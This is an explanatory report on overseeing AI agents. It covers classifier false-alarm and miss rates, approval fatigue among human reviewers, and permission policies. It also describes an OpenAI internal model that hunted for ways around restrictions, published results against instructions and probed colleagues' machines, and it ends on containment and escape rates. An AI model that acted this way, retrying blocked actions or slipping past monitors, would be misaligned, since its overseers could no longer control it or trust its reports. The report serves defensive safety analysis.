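Anthropic's classifier reduced false alarms by working in two stages. The first stage, a quick filter, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. A second stage then reviewed the flagged actions more carefully, which cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true share could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%.

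These rates are per action, so if false alarms were independent, a run of 200 actions would have a 55% chance of at least one. Anthropic makes false alarms less disruptive by letting the agent look for a safer way to continue instead of ending the session. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the agent must stop and ask a person. This limit matters because each new attempt is another chance to get past the classifier. If the classifier missed 17% of harmful actions independently, an agent that tried three versions of the same harmful action would get at least one through 43% of the time.

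Another approach is to stop a flagged run unless someone clears the alarm. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the 10,940 alarms in the example arrived evenly over a month, about 15 would arrive each hour and take 76 minutes to check. One reviewer could not keep up, so the company would have to hire more reviewers or lose good work to false alarms that nobody cleared in time.

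### Approval fatigue

People who have to review many harmless requests tend to stop reading them carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the participants refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

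Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. People who approve requests quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests, which would explain part of the decline. But even if careful professionals caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

The study also suggests that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 that it allowed, or about 5%. Using both checks would therefore have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

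Independent studies also point to approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% believed they read them carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% approved requests by default. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 cases of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied.

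Asking a reviewer to check more actions can make an agent less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes less reliable with each additional one. When the system sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous actions went ahead, compared with 57% when it sent every action. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it, so the best proportion of actions to send to real reviewers could be quite different.

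Reducing the number of approval requests isn't always enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who reviewed every action. Users in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

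The test was probably too short for fatigue to explain the approvals. Some users may not have realised that an action was outside the task, or may not have minded. If a company knows that an agent never needs to take a certain action, it should forbid the action instead of asking someone to approve it.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent permission requests and an automatic reviewer they have little control over.

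People seem to give more thought to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users let agents do more without approval but interrupt them more often. A company could therefore ask people to review the plan and the few irreversible steps, and leave routine actions to automatic checks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

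### OpenAI's long-running internal model

A person who approves actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence, just as an automatic check that judges each step separately can (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI described encountering this problem with an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, and OpenAI was letting staff use it on a limited basis under monitoring. It then misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it was told to post its results only on the company's chat app, but it also published them on a public website, as the project's guidelines asked.

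OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far for signs that the model is evading a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. Users can also see more of what the model has done.

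OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and running it again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. They still missed some cases, all of which OpenAI judged low in severity. In one, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI then restored limited access, and said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

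This account shows the value of a staged release, because OpenAI found the failures while few people were using the model. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because OpenAI didn't say how many cases the monitor caught or missed, or how many runs the model had made since its return. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, so a replay without a failure could have been luck, and replaying known failures can't show whether the monitor would recognise a new kind. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which could also make them miss more failures.

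Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but objected that the company had redeployed it without fixing the underlying problem. The new safeguards mostly caught the model's attempts to evade restrictions instead of removing its tendency to make them. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence but not as a lasting solution, because a more capable model will get around restrictions in ways nobody anticipated.

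### Containment and more capable agents

Containment means limiting what an agent can reach and damage, whatever it tries to do, so it helps regardless of what caused a failure. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout argues that instructions and guardrails can't make up for weaknesses in the infrastructure. The PocketOS case supports this view.

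However, more capable agents are better at finding such weaknesses. OpenAI's long-running model got past a restriction that had stopped earlier models. OpenAI's summary of the Hugging Face attack says that its agents exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure to reach the internet. Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, asks how people can keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. His question concerns future systems, but these incidents suggest that containment can fail well before agents become that powerful.

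A newer model may also try to break restrictions less often, as OpenAI found with Astra. What matters is how often an agent succeeds:

rate of escapes = rate of attempts × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an old model tries to get past its restrictions in one run in 1,000 and succeeds in 1% of those attempts. It escapes once in 100,000 runs. If a new model tries only once in 10,000 runs but succeeds 20% of the time, it escapes once in 50,000 runs. The new model makes fewer attempts but escapes twice as often, so the company is less safe unless it also improves its defences.

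Greater capability weakens some measures more than others. An agent that answers customers has little opportunity to interfere with a spending limit at the company's bank or a backup at another provider, so containment can make most of its remaining failures tolerable, except those that reveal private information. Containment is much less dependable for an agent that looks for security flaws or maintains the company's permissions, backups or monitoring, because its work gives it the access and skills to defeat containment. Before giving such an agent a more capable model, a company should retest its defences with the new model in an isolated copy of its systems.
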